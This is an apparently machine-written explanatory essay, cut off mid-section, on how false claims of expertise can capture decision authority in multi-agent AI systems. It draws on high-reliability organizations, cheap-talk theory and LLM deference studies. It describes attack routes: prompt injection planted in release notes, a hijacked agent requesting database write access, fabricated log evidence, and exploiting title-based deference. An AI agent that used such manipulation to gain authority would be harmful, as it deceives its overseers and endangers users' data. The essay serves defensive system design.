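# False claims of expertise as a way to take decision authority in systems of AI agents

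## How authority moves to the best-informed agent, and how a false claim can capture it

In a system of AI agents, an agent makes a false claim of expertise when it says it knows more than the others about a problem but does not. This becomes a security problem when the system lets whichever agent knows most decide. An attacker who controls one agent, or can influence what it writes, can then take over the decision by making that agent sound like the one that understands the problem, without stealing a password or breaking a permission check. An agent that nobody has attacked can gain the same power if it is wrong but sounds sure.

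An agent system consists of several AI agents that share a task, exchange messages and can act through tools, for instance by querying a database or restarting a server. Its allocation rule determines which agent holds decision authority at a given moment. Decision authority is the power to choose an action that the system will then carry out. Many allocation rules are fixed, so the database agent, for example, always decides about the database. Others let authority move during an anomaly, which is a state that the system's ordinary procedures do not cover, such as an unexplained outage. This idea comes from research on human organizations. Those organizations take precautions when they move authority, and the designer of an agent system can easily leave these precautions out.

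### Deference to expertise in high-reliability organizations

A high-reliability organization works with hazardous technology under constant pressure and still has fewer serious accidents than those conditions would suggest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study such organizations in the 1980s. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) lists three under study: the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) gives deference to expertise as the last of its five principles of high-reliability organizing. To defer is to adopt another's judgment in place of one's own because of who the other is or seems to be. In routine work, people on a carrier or in a control room follow rank and procedure.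 When something unexpected happens, decisions move to the people who know most about it, whatever their rank. Weick and Sutcliffe add that experience alone does not make someone an expert, since people often repeat the same experience and learn little from it.

Aircraft carriers are the best-known case. On paper, a carrier has a steep hierarchy and stronger means of enforcing orders than any civilian employer, but Rochlin and colleagues observed a much flatter structure during flight operations. Events on the flight deck can happen too quickly for an appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority and duty to suspend flight operations when circumstances call for it, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was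 right. Roberts, Stout and Halpern (1994), in *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, also found that decision processes on two nuclear-powered carriers changed often, and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. They connected these changes with the technical complexity of the work, the interdependence of tasks, and the catastrophic results that rare events can have.

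The sailor, however, can only order a halt. Nobody on the bridge has to work out whether the sailor knows more than the officers do, because a needless halt wastes some time, while a missed hazard can destroy an aircraft. The power to do something new, such as overriding a safety limit, is harder to grant safely because granting it by mistake can itself cause the damage. An organization has to know in advance whose judgment deserves that kind of power.

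Carrier crews acquire this knowledge slowly. Almost the entire crew of a ship turns over about every forty months, so its members can't rely on having known each other for long. Continuity comes in large part from the chief petty officers, senior enlisted men who often have long service in one specialty and move among similar ships. One flight-deck chief told the researchers about promoting younger men: "The ones that get it we make POs" (petty officers). A man's rating is therefore partly a record of what his superiors have watched him do. Before a deployment, the crew spends many weeks qualifying the deck to handle single aircraft, and many more working up to dense traffic.

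The checking continues during operations. To catch a landing aircraft, the crew must set four arresting-gear engines for its speed and weight, and as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening as the settings are relayed. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded case of a reportable setting error that lost an aircraft. This record depended on training, the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs and redundant checks, not on deference alone.

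Nuclear power plants certify expertise more formally. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires reactor operators to hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator. Applicants must pass a written examination and an operating test. Before that, they must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power level, on the plant or on a simulator of it. A candidate who fails must wait two months before applying again. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one, so nobody can get a licence just by applying often. The operators on duty when an alarm sounds have therefore already had their competence tested by someone else.

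Decisions after the alarm fit the theory less neatly. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows a plant to depart from its licence conditions in an emergency, if the public needs protection at once and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator is generally the lowest-ranking person who may approve this. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) says that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. Those managers need not hold an operator's licence or get the agreement of anyone who does. Authority therefore moves up the hierarchy during the emergency, possibly away from the person who passed the examination, and the licence guarantees a minimum of competence only when nobody more senior is available. *Deference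 to expertise* thus describes some practices in some parts of these organizations. The later volume *Organizing for Reliability* similarly notes that the units studied in the original research were parts of larger organizations and did not necessarily represent the whole.

Deference can also go wrong when the expert is genuine. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned fire over 300 acres of the Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. The fire escaped, destroyed 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage around Los Alamos. Weick and Sutcliffe find too little deference early on. At 3 a.m. the burn boss, Mike Powell, asked for a fresh crew, but a temporary dispatcher would not approve one until a supervisor came in at 7. Weick and Sutcliffe also raise what they call a remote possibility, that there was too much deference later. Paul Gleason, a firefighter with a legendary reputation, took over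 the next day, and others may have watched the fire less closely because they assumed he would catch any problem.

Powell's own qualification covered fires of low complexity but not high complexity. He rated the planned burn as low to moderate, using the wrong scale, which he had found on the Internet. The correct scale would have given moderate to high. Powell was competent and his qualification was real, but he had put the fire in the wrong class. Advance certification works only if the certificate covers the event at hand, and in an anomaly people do not yet know whether it does.

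### The handover between agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an AI system that interacts with an environment through observation and actions, often in pursuit of a specified goal. It focuses on agents that combine a large language model with software that gives it tools, memory and a way to exchange messages. Companies have reasons to run several such agents together. For example, an agent that processes new employees has to coordinate with one that opens their computer accounts and another that sets up their pay. The report warns that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own. One failure it lists is agents acting on wrong assumptions about what other agents know. Here, "know" and "claim" describe what an agent has access to and what it outputs, without implying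 a humanlike mind.

If designers carry deference to expertise over to such a system, it becomes a procedure with five steps, each open to attack at its own point:

1. An agent or a monitoring program detects an anomaly. It does so from telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces by which a computer system reports its own state. An attacker who can cause a real fault, or falsify the telemetry, can choose the moment at which authority starts to move.
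2. An agent makes an expertise claim, a statement that it knows more than others about the matter to be decided, and thereby becomes the claimant. An attacker can write the claim or can plant text that leads the agent to write it.
3. A decider, which may be another agent, a person or a program, judges the claim. If the decider has only the message to go on, confident wording and technical detail can take the place of evidence, and researchers have run experiments on how readily language models yield to them. An attacker may also go after the decider itself.
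4. Authority passes to the claimant, usually as a new permission. The weak point is the size of the grant, which may be wider than the repair requires or may remain in force after the incident.
5. The claimant acts. It may do something other than what it announced, or it may do exactly what it announced on the strength of a wrong diagnosis. Either way the action can overwrite the data that would have exposed the error.

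The organizations that run aircraft carriers and reactor control rooms do most of the work of judging expertise before an emergency begins. An agent system without that preparation must do all of it in the third step, when time is shortest and the decider understands least.

Expertise is also harder to define among agents. Sailors differ because they have spent years doing different jobs, while two agents may run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the data they can see. When one agent knows more about a fault, it has usually read something the others have not, such as the record of the latest software release. A claim of expertise is therefore worth taking seriously, since the agent may have information the others need, but it is hard to check because the others cannot see what that agent saw.

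### The checkout incident

A hypothetical online shop runs five agents. A coordinator assigns work to the others and can grant temporary permissions. A database agent reads and changes the database of orders and payments. A network agent watches traffic and can reroute it. A security agent reads the access logs and can suspend accounts. A deployment agent installs new versions of the shop's software and can restore earlier ones, but it has no permission to change the database.

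One afternoon, customers can fill their baskets, but their orders fail at checkout. No written procedure matches the symptoms, so the coordinator asks the other four agents to investigate. The database, network and security agents report what they can see but offer no explanation. The deployment agent says it recognizes the fault and that the latest release left part of the orders table in the old format and part in the new one. It asks for write access to the database to repair the table.

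Normally, each of the shop's agents makes decisions within its own area. During an outage that no procedure covers, the allocation rule lets the coordinator give decision authority to the agent that best understands the problem. This makes the coordinator the decider and the deployment agent the claimant.

The coordinator has good reasons to grant the request. New releases are a common cause of outages, and the deployment agent installed this one. The agent could restore the earlier version without new permissions, but that might not repair records the new version had already changed. Every minute of delay costs the shop sales. But write access would let the agent alter or delete any order in the database, and a repair based on a wrong diagnosis could turn a temporary outage into permanent data loss. The agent's account is plausible, but so far the coordinator has no evidence for it beyond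 the agent's own statement.

### Three kinds of claim and three kinds of claimant

An agent can support a request for authority with several kinds of claim, and a decider needs a different check for each. "I am the database administrator" is a claim of identity, which a program can test against a cryptographic key or some other credential. "I was told I may do this" is a claim of permission, which the decider can check by looking up the relevant policy or asking whoever is supposed to have given the order. "I know the cause" is a claim of expertise, and the decider has nothing comparable to look up. Its truth depends on the state of the broken system, which everyone is still trying to determine.

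The claims are also independent of one another. In the checkout incident, the coordinator may have excellent proof that the message came from the deployment agent, and it can see that the agent has no permission to change the database. Neither fact is evidence of whether the orders table is damaged. But the allocation rule connects the claims by letting an agent gain permission through a claim of knowledge. If the coordinator accepts a false diagnosis, the deployment agent will write to the database with valid credentials under a valid grant, and an access-control system that only compares actions with permissions will not block the write.

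If the diagnosis is false, an attacker may control the deployment agent and may have written the message to get access to the customer records. The attacker could have gained control by taking over the computer the agent runs on or by changing its standing instructions.

The agent may also be working as its owner configured it but have been misled by prompt injection, in which someone places text in data the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it works on as text in the same input, and although developers train models to tell the two apart, models don't do so reliably. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the agent, only to something it reads, such as a web page, a customer's support ticket or a comment in a piece of software. In the shop, the planted text might be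 in the notes that accompany the new release and lead the deployment agent to make both the diagnosis and the request for access.

Or the agent may simply be wrong, without anyone having interfered. It may have matched the symptoms to an earlier outage that looked similar but had a different cause. If its stated confidence is regularly higher than its accuracy, the agent is overconfident.

All three histories can end in identical messages. The same model writes the text, with the same fluency and command of technical terms, and sends it over the same channel under the same credentials. An identity check will succeed in every case except, perhaps, when an outside attacker is impersonating the agent. The coordinator also cannot rely on signs of deceit, because an attacker will try to avoid leaving any and a mistaken agent has nothing to hide. An agent influenced by injected text may present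 the planted diagnosis just as it would present one it had reached from the logs.

The difference matters after the incident, because the shop's engineers would revoke a stolen agent's credentials, find and remove the planted text after an injection, or correct how an honestly mistaken agent forms and reports its diagnoses. But while the checkout is down, the coordinator has to decide without knowing which of the three has happened. It would be unwise to assume an attacker. Reid and colleagues judged in July 2025 that most of the risks organizations faced from AI agents came from insufficient capability, and fewer from strategic deception by the models. Their analysis excluded adversarial settings, so it doesn't estimate how often outsiders hijack agents. It is still a reason to want a handover procedure that holds up against honest mistakes as well as lies.

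## How much an unsupported claim of expertise should count

In the checkout incident, the coordinator's only evidence is a confident diagnosis from the deployment agent. The diagnosis deserves less weight the more often an agent that did not understand the fault would have sent the same message.

### What a claim adds to the prior

Four agents are investigating the outage. If the coordinator had no reason to favour any of them, it would give each a probability of 0.25 of being the best informed. The deployment agent installed the latest release, so suppose the coordinator gives it a slightly higher probability, 0.3. This starting value is called the prior.

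Suppose also that an agent claims expertise 90% of the time when it really is the best informed, and 60% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 similar outages, the deployment agent would be the best informed in 300 and would make the claim in 270 of those. It would also make the claim in 420 of the other 700. Only 270 of the 690 claims would be true, so a claim raises the probability from 0.3 to about 0.39. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

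P(best informed | claim) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The claim affects the probability only through the likelihood ratio, which is 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5. The odds before the claim were 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.39. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, since it gives nobody a reason to revise a belief. If poorly informed agents learn to claim expertise 90% of the time too, the claim becomes neutral and the probability stays at 0.3. An allocation rule that rewards claims encourages agents to do this. Attackers have a reason to claim expertise, and developers who select agents by how many tasks they win may end up with agents that claim too much.

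Now suppose the deployment agent adds evidence that a well-informed agent could produce 90% of the time and any other agent only 5% of the time. It might list ten orders that the release left in the old format, which the database agent could look up. In the 1,000 outages, 270 well-informed agents and 35 others would produce such a list, so the probability that the agent is well informed rises to about 0.89. Nearly all of the increase comes from how rarely other agents can produce the list. Raising the 90% to 100% would increase the probability only to 0.90, while halving the 5% to 2.5% would increase it to 0.94. A decider should therefore ask how easily an uninformed agent could have produced the evidence. For security, the rate must stay at 5% even when an attacker is trying to look like an expert, which is harder to establish than a rate among honest agents.

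### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such a message can still be informative, using the example of a company that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. In the first version, Sally and the company both want the job to match her ability. She would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability were high and would struggle in the demanding one if it were low, so she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would say "my ability is high" either way, so the company learns nothing from the statement and does best to ignore it.

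A deployment agent under an attacker's control is in Sally's second position, because the attacker wants write access whether or not the orders table is damaged. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, lists the case where the sender always prefers the same one of the receiver's two actions as one in which every equilibrium is uninformative. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its own behaviour alone.) *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model in which both trustworthy and untrustworthy senders want the receiver to cooperate. Messages in that model convey nothing if sending them has no downside, but they convey some information if the downside is slightly larger for one type of sender than the other.

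*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a sender's interests partly agree with the receiver's, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, not the exact value.

In a standard version of the model, applied to the shop, let ω be the amount of access the repair needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the deployment agent knows ω. The coordinator's ideal grant is ω, and the agent's is ω + b, where b is small and positive. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual grant and its ideal.

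If b = 0.12 and the coordinator believed exact figures, the agent would do best by adding 0.12 to the truth. The coordinator would learn to subtract 0.12, the agent would then gain by adding more, and exact figures would no longer be informative. The agent could instead report only "a little" when ω is below 0.26 and "a lot" when it is above, and the coordinator would grant the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. At ω = 0.26 the agent's ideal grant is 0.38, halfway between the two, so either report serves it equally well. Below 0.26 it does better with "a little" and above 0.26 with "a lot", so it never gains by lying.

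The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. A free message can convey more when the interests are closer. There is room for seven ranges when b = 0.01 and for two when b = 0.12. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left, and the message carries no information.

Language models do not behave quite as this theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as senders, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Without special instructions, the models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so a receiver that knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. At b = 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows. The four reasoning models could often state the correct ranges when the prompt gave the number of ranges,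 but they did not use them unprompted.

This is mildly reassuring about agents that nobody has attacked, since their messages may reveal more than their incentives would suggest. It provides little evidence about agents that have been attacked. In the experiment, the receiver had already learned the senders' habits, so vague messages would have lowered the senders' own payoff. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the results do not show what the models would do when vagueness would raise their payoff. An attacker who writes the message can also bypass the model's habits. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which human receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

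Shared interests do not guarantee that a claim of expertise is informative. An agent may have exactly the coordinator's goal and still claim expertise it lacks because it overestimates what it knows. Cheap-talk models assume that the sender has observed the truth, but in an anomaly perhaps no agent has.

Even a sender that always wants the same thing can convey some information by comparing options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The seller can credibly say which good is better, because naming the wrong one gains nothing, and buyers then buy two-thirds of the time instead of half. By analogy, a coordinator may learn more by asking which of two tables is damaged than by asking whether a repair is necessary. But this works only if the claimant is indifferent between the tables, so it fails against an attacker who wants customer records. Wolitzky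 also doubts that such equilibria would survive small changes in the sender's preferences.

### Verifiable claims and the meaning of silence

The theory changes if the receiver can catch a lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing, but any statement it makes must be true, because the buyer can open the box later and enforce a guarantee. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer also concludes that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Any seller with apples therefore does best to disclose the exact number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them.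 Buyers assume that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters.

If the deployment agent can easily list damaged orders, its failure to list any counts against its claim of expertise. With the rates used above, a well-informed agent fails to produce the list 10% of the time and any other agent 95% of the time. When an agent produces no list, the probability that it is well informed therefore falls from 0.3 to about 0.04. A coordinator that asks for evidence but leaves its estimate unchanged when none arrives ignores this information.

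The inference from silence depends on several conditions, and an outage can break each of them. One is that the receiver knows the sender has the information. During an outage, a well-informed agent may have lost access to the logs it would cite. If such agents could produce the list only 40% of the time, silence would lower the probability that an agent understands the fault from 0.3 to only 0.21. A decider that counted silence as heavily against an agent as before would turn away many agents that do understand the fault.

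Evidence can also take too long to explain. Grossman's example is a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would take years of medical school to convey. The doctor may say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, but a patient cannot easily verify that, partly because "best" is so vague. "I recognize this fault" is similarly vague and hard to verify, unlike "order 4,182 has no currency field."

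How much the receiver can take in also matters. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of a salesman's N facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, and the buyer allows for this but never sees the other facts. An agent with 50,000 log lines can likewise select the twenty that best fit its diagnosis, and all twenty may be authentic. The coordinator would do better to choose the sample itself, or have another agent draw it at random.

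Finally, the result depends on the sender being unable to lie. A language model can write a convincing log entry as easily as a diagnosis, so text that looks like a log is cheap talk until someone confirms where it came from. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most messages between agents probably fall between them, and a record whose origin can be checked would move a message toward the verifiable end.

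In Grossman's model, when buyers cannot verify quality at all, the seller offers a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. A seller of bad cars would lose money on such a warranty. An agent could similarly agree to have its repair reversed unless orders start going through again. This would discourage a claimant that cares whether the repair works, but not an attacker who copies the customer records in the first minute, because the attacker loses nothing when the repair fails.

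### Goldman's problem of choosing between experts

Suppose the network agent now offers a rival diagnosis, a broken connection to the payment service. The coordinator has to choose between two specialists without understanding either subject. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studied this problem for human laypeople. An expert in Goldman's sense has a large body of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge between the experts. Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

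Novices can rarely judge the arguments directly, because only an expert could assess many of the premises. But they can watch the debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other does not, that is some indication that the first knows more. Goldman gives less weight to quick and smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Both signs are weaker when the debaters are language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that if systems can explain things compellingly without being competent, the features people use to judge trustworthiness may mislead them. A model can generate an answer to nearly any objection in seconds, whether or not it has seen the relevant logs. Between two such claimants, winning the debate is almost no evidence of greater knowledge, so the coordinator can rely only on the parts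 of the argument that it can look up.

Counting the agents that agree overstates the evidence for a claim. Goldman considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement is certain whether the guru is right or wrong, so it adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Agreement that is less than certain also adds nothing if it is equally likely either way. Suppose the coordinator gives the deployment agent's diagnosis a probability of 0.39, and the security agent would endorse it 80% of the time whether it was true or false. The endorsement leaves the probability at 0.39. If the security agent would endorse a true diagnosis 80% of the time but a false one only 40%, its endorsement raises the probability to 0.56. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same release notes may resemble the guru and follower, and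 text planted in the notes could mislead both. Agreement counts for more when the second agent reached the diagnosis from different telemetry.

Third-party appraisals, such as degrees, licences and ratings, still count as evidence if the coordinator can confirm that an outside examiner tested this agent, in its present configuration, on this kind of fault. A credential that appears only in the claimant's own message is just another unsupported claim. Deciders built on language models have particular difficulty discounting such claims. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that the more expertise an endorser was said to have, the further models moved toward the endorsed answer, whether or not it was right.

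An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a human novice to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The coordinator cannot investigate the deployment agent in this way, because the agent's owner may have configured it with no conflict of interest while a planted instruction serves someone else's interests. The request may give a weak hint, because an attacker has more use than an honest agent for access beyond what the repair needs, but an honest agent may also ask for too much.

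Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about expertise, and explains how a novice can judge them. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, a person who could not have said how to fix an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. The shop could therefore record each agent's diagnoses and what happened next, which would help expose an overconfident agent. These records would help much less against a takeover, because an attacker who seizes an agent also acquires its good record. Even for an honest agent, a record on routine faults may be poor evidence of how it will handle one that no procedure covers, just as Mike Powell's qualification at Bandelier did not cover the fire he was burning.

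The coordinator could also judge the issue itself, an option Goldman mostly sets aside. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes this from judging the people who testify, and calls it extremely unpromising for a novice because experts have the advantage of training. But a coordinator agent may run on the same model as the deployment agent and lack only the data that agent has read. Giving the coordinator the release record could make it a second investigator. This takes time and exposes the coordinator to any text an attacker planted in the record, but no human layperson can catch up with a specialist with so little effort.

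### The handover threshold

How sure the coordinator needs to be depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Let p be the probability that the claimant is right, G the gain from handing authority to a claimant that is right, and L the loss from handing it to one that is wrong. The coordinator measures both against what would happen if it kept authority where it is. Handing over has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

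p > L / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 90, the coordinator should hand over the decision only if p exceeds 0.9, so even the evidence that raised p to 0.89 is not quite enough. If a limit on the claimant's powers cuts L to 10, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the same evidence is more than enough. The claim alone, which gives a p of 0.39, is not enough in either case.

The table is based on the same G of 10, the same prior of 0.3, and an assumed 90% chance that a well-informed agent passes whatever check the coordinator uses. A further assumption, made for simplicity, is that the best-informed agent is always right and every other agent is always wrong.

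| Loss if wrong (L) | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Largest share of poorly informed agents that may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.90 | 21 | 4% |
| 40 | 0.80 | 9.3 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.3 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 77% |

Checking claims and limiting powers can thus partly replace each other. If the loss is 90, the coordinator needs a check that lets through no more than 4% of the agents that lack the knowledge they claim. An unsupported claim is enough when the loss is 5, as it is when a sailor halts flight operations on an aircraft carrier.

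Limiting an agent's powers can only partly substitute for checking its expertise, because a limit can also reduce the gain. If a restriction prevents most of the repair and cuts G from 10 to 2 while cutting L from 90 to 18, the threshold is still 0.9. Checking cannot always make up for wide powers either. Suppose that the best-informed agent is right 80% of the time and the others are right 20% of the time. If evidence raises the probability that the claimant is the best informed to 0.89, the probability that its diagnosis is true is only about 0.73. Complete certainty that the claimant is the best informed would raise this to 0.8, still below the 0.9 that a loss of 90 requires.

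The threshold also depends on the alternative to a handover. If restoring the earlier version of the software would recover 7 of the 10 units of value, a correct repair gains only 3 more and a wrong one loses 97, counting the 7 forgone, so the threshold rises to 0.97.

The coordinator can also take the claimant's advice without giving it authority, for example by having the database agent examine the proposed repair and carry it out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) compare advice with delegation in a model where an expert chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves the expert's own preferences. An expert who can only advise knows that the decision-maker will discount self-serving advice, and in some problems this leads the expert to gather information equally useful to both. In those problems, advice does better than delegation. For the shop, advice would also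 keep write access away from an agent that an attacker might control, though a wrong repair would do the same damage whichever agent carried it out.

The coordinator can calculate these thresholds only if it knows L. In an anomaly it usually does not, because predicting the damage from a wrong repair requires some of the same understanding as finding the right one. If L is uncertain, the formula should use the average loss over all the ways the claimant could be wrong, and rare disasters can account for most of that average. Suppose an honest mistake would cause a loss of 10 and an attack a loss of 200. If one false claim in ten comes from an attacker, the average loss is 29 and the threshold is 0.74. If half of them do, the average is 105 and the threshold is 0.91. The coordinator has little basis for estimating the mix, especially because attackers will prefer to make claims when a grant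 would do the most harm.

The claimant may offer its own estimate, such as that the repair will touch only yesterday's orders. This is also an unsupported claim of expertise, and accepting it would let the claimant lower the standard of proof it has to meet. Limits set on the claimant's powers before the incident give the coordinator an upper bound on L that doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis. The bound applies only to harms those limits cover. A rule that lets the deployment agent change at most 100 orders limits how many it can corrupt, but if its permissions also let it read the whole table, it can still copy every customer's record.

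## What makes a language-model agent believe a claimed expert

In the checkout incident, an unsupported claim should raise the coordinator's estimate only from 0.3 to about 0.39. A coordinator that runs on a language model decides from a prompt containing the other agents' messages, without doing that calculation. A job title, a remark about someone's experience or the length of an argument can change its decision. Several research groups have measured how readily single deciders defer, mostly by varying one such cue at a time.

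### Job titles

Designers often give agents titles such as "expert" or "supervisor" because they expect the titles to improve the agents' work. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested how such titles affect a conversation between two agents. One agent had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. The researchers used a standard classification of social power to sort the titles into three groups: formal office (judge, foreman, management), personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and knowledge (specialist, expert, attorney). The two agents' instructions were otherwise identical.

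The General Public agent and the titled agent discussed which of two texts was better, alternating for 12 messages, with the General Public agent speaking first. After messages 1, 4, 8 and 12, the General Public agent scored both texts, and the researchers compared its preference with the one the titled agent had given after message 2. They kept the scores out of the conversation. The General Public agent gave its first scores before hearing from the titled agent, so a later rise in agreement measures how far it moved toward the titled agent's view.

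The table shows the rise between messages 1 and 4 in percentage points. Each value is the average for the three titles in a group, calculated from the published figures. FairEval supplied 80 pairs of texts and Topical-Chat supplied 60.

| Model and dataset | Formal office | Personal respect | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10 | 12 | 10 |
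| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 11 | 9 | 8 |

With GPT-4o, expert titles influenced the other agent more than titles of formal office did. Choi and colleagues report the same pattern for DeepSeek R1, but these averages do not show it. Expert and office titles tie on one dataset, and office titles have more influence on the other. There was little room for a difference with R1, because agreement was already between 78% and 93% before the titled agent wrote anything. The evidence that expert titles have more influence than office titles therefore rests on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

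A title had little influence unless the agent holding it gave a definite opinion. GPT-4o in the titled role gave the two texts equal scores in 12% to 45% of cases, and the General Public agent rarely adopted the tie. When the "expert" preferred one text on Topical-Chat, agreement rose from 49% to 95%. In an outage, an honest agent that reports its uncertainty may therefore lose influence to an attacker, who can always write a definite diagnosis.

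Agreement might also rise because the titled agent argued well. To rule this out, the researchers took finished conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second speaker's title. Agreement still rose for most titles, but it also rose when the speaker had no expert title. With GPT-4o on FairEval, agreement between two General Public agents rose from 91.3% to 98.8%, a gain of 7.5 points, while the three expert titles gained 6.6 on average. With R1 on the same data, the expert titles gained 16 points and the untitled pair only 5, but the untitled pair started at 94% and could gain at most 6.

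A title had a clearer effect on the agent that held it than on the other agent. With GPT-4o on FairEval, the second speaker agreed with the first speaker's opening view 91% of the time when it had no title, but only 61% to 66% when it had an expert title. Choi and colleagues conclude that the titled agent holds its position, while the untitled agent stays flexible more than it yields to authority. They recorded the titled agent's view only once, after message 2, so they are inferring that it held that view for the rest of the conversation.

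If the inference is right, a title can do harm even when the decider ignores it. Suppose the shop's engineers wrote "you are the release expert" into the deployment agent's instructions. If the database agent then objected to a wrong diagnosis, the deployment agent might be less willing to revise it. The coordinator would see the deployment agent hold its position throughout while the other agent conceded points.

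### An endorsement in the decider's own instructions

The strongest effect in this literature comes from a simulated clinic in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where five agents worked in a fixed sequence to choose a patient's treatment. The first agent added risk scores to the case. A guideline agent then recommended plan A, which was correct. Next, a "senior clinician", whose instructions made it favour common diagnoses and discount "paper data", recommended plan B, which looked safe but was wrong. An auditor checked for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors, and a summarizer issued the final plan.

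The researchers ran two versions of this pipeline ten times each. In one version, nothing in the auditor's or summarizer's instructions singled out the clinician, and the final plan was A every time. In the other, their instructions described the clinician as highly experienced. Both agents switched to B, and the final plan was B every time. The clinician's recommendation was the same in both versions, and no instruction told any agent to follow it.

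With only ten runs, even a result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The auditor was also instructed not to add clinical reasoning of its own. That restriction cannot explain the reversal by itself, because the same auditor kept plan A under the same restriction when the endorsement was absent. The order of the messages cannot explain it by itself either, because the clinician always spoke after the guideline agent.

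The instructions that praised the clinician also included a warning that authorities may be wrong, but it did not prevent failure in any run. From their 15 scenarios, Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings in a prompt are often not enough, and they recommend rules that the surrounding system enforces. They also cite research on people, in which hiding authority labels or prompting reflection reduced excessive deference. Among agents, a program can easily delete a label before the auditor reads the case, but this also removes any useful information the label carried.

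The pipeline's designers, not the clinician itself, described the clinician as experienced, in text that the auditor and summarizer had every reason to treat as reliable. The experiment is therefore a good model of a system that lets authority move to the best-informed agent, but a poor model of an agent that praises itself. A coordinator needs some description of what each agent is good at, and its instructions are the natural place for that description. An attacker who takes over the deployment agent benefits from the description without having to make any claim.

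### Competence, length and appeals to credibility

The way a message is written can also suggest expertise. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one representative agent answered multiple-choice questions after reading answers and reasons from five peers. Some peers were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer. The representative saw the peers only as numbered agents, so it could not use titles to judge their expertise.

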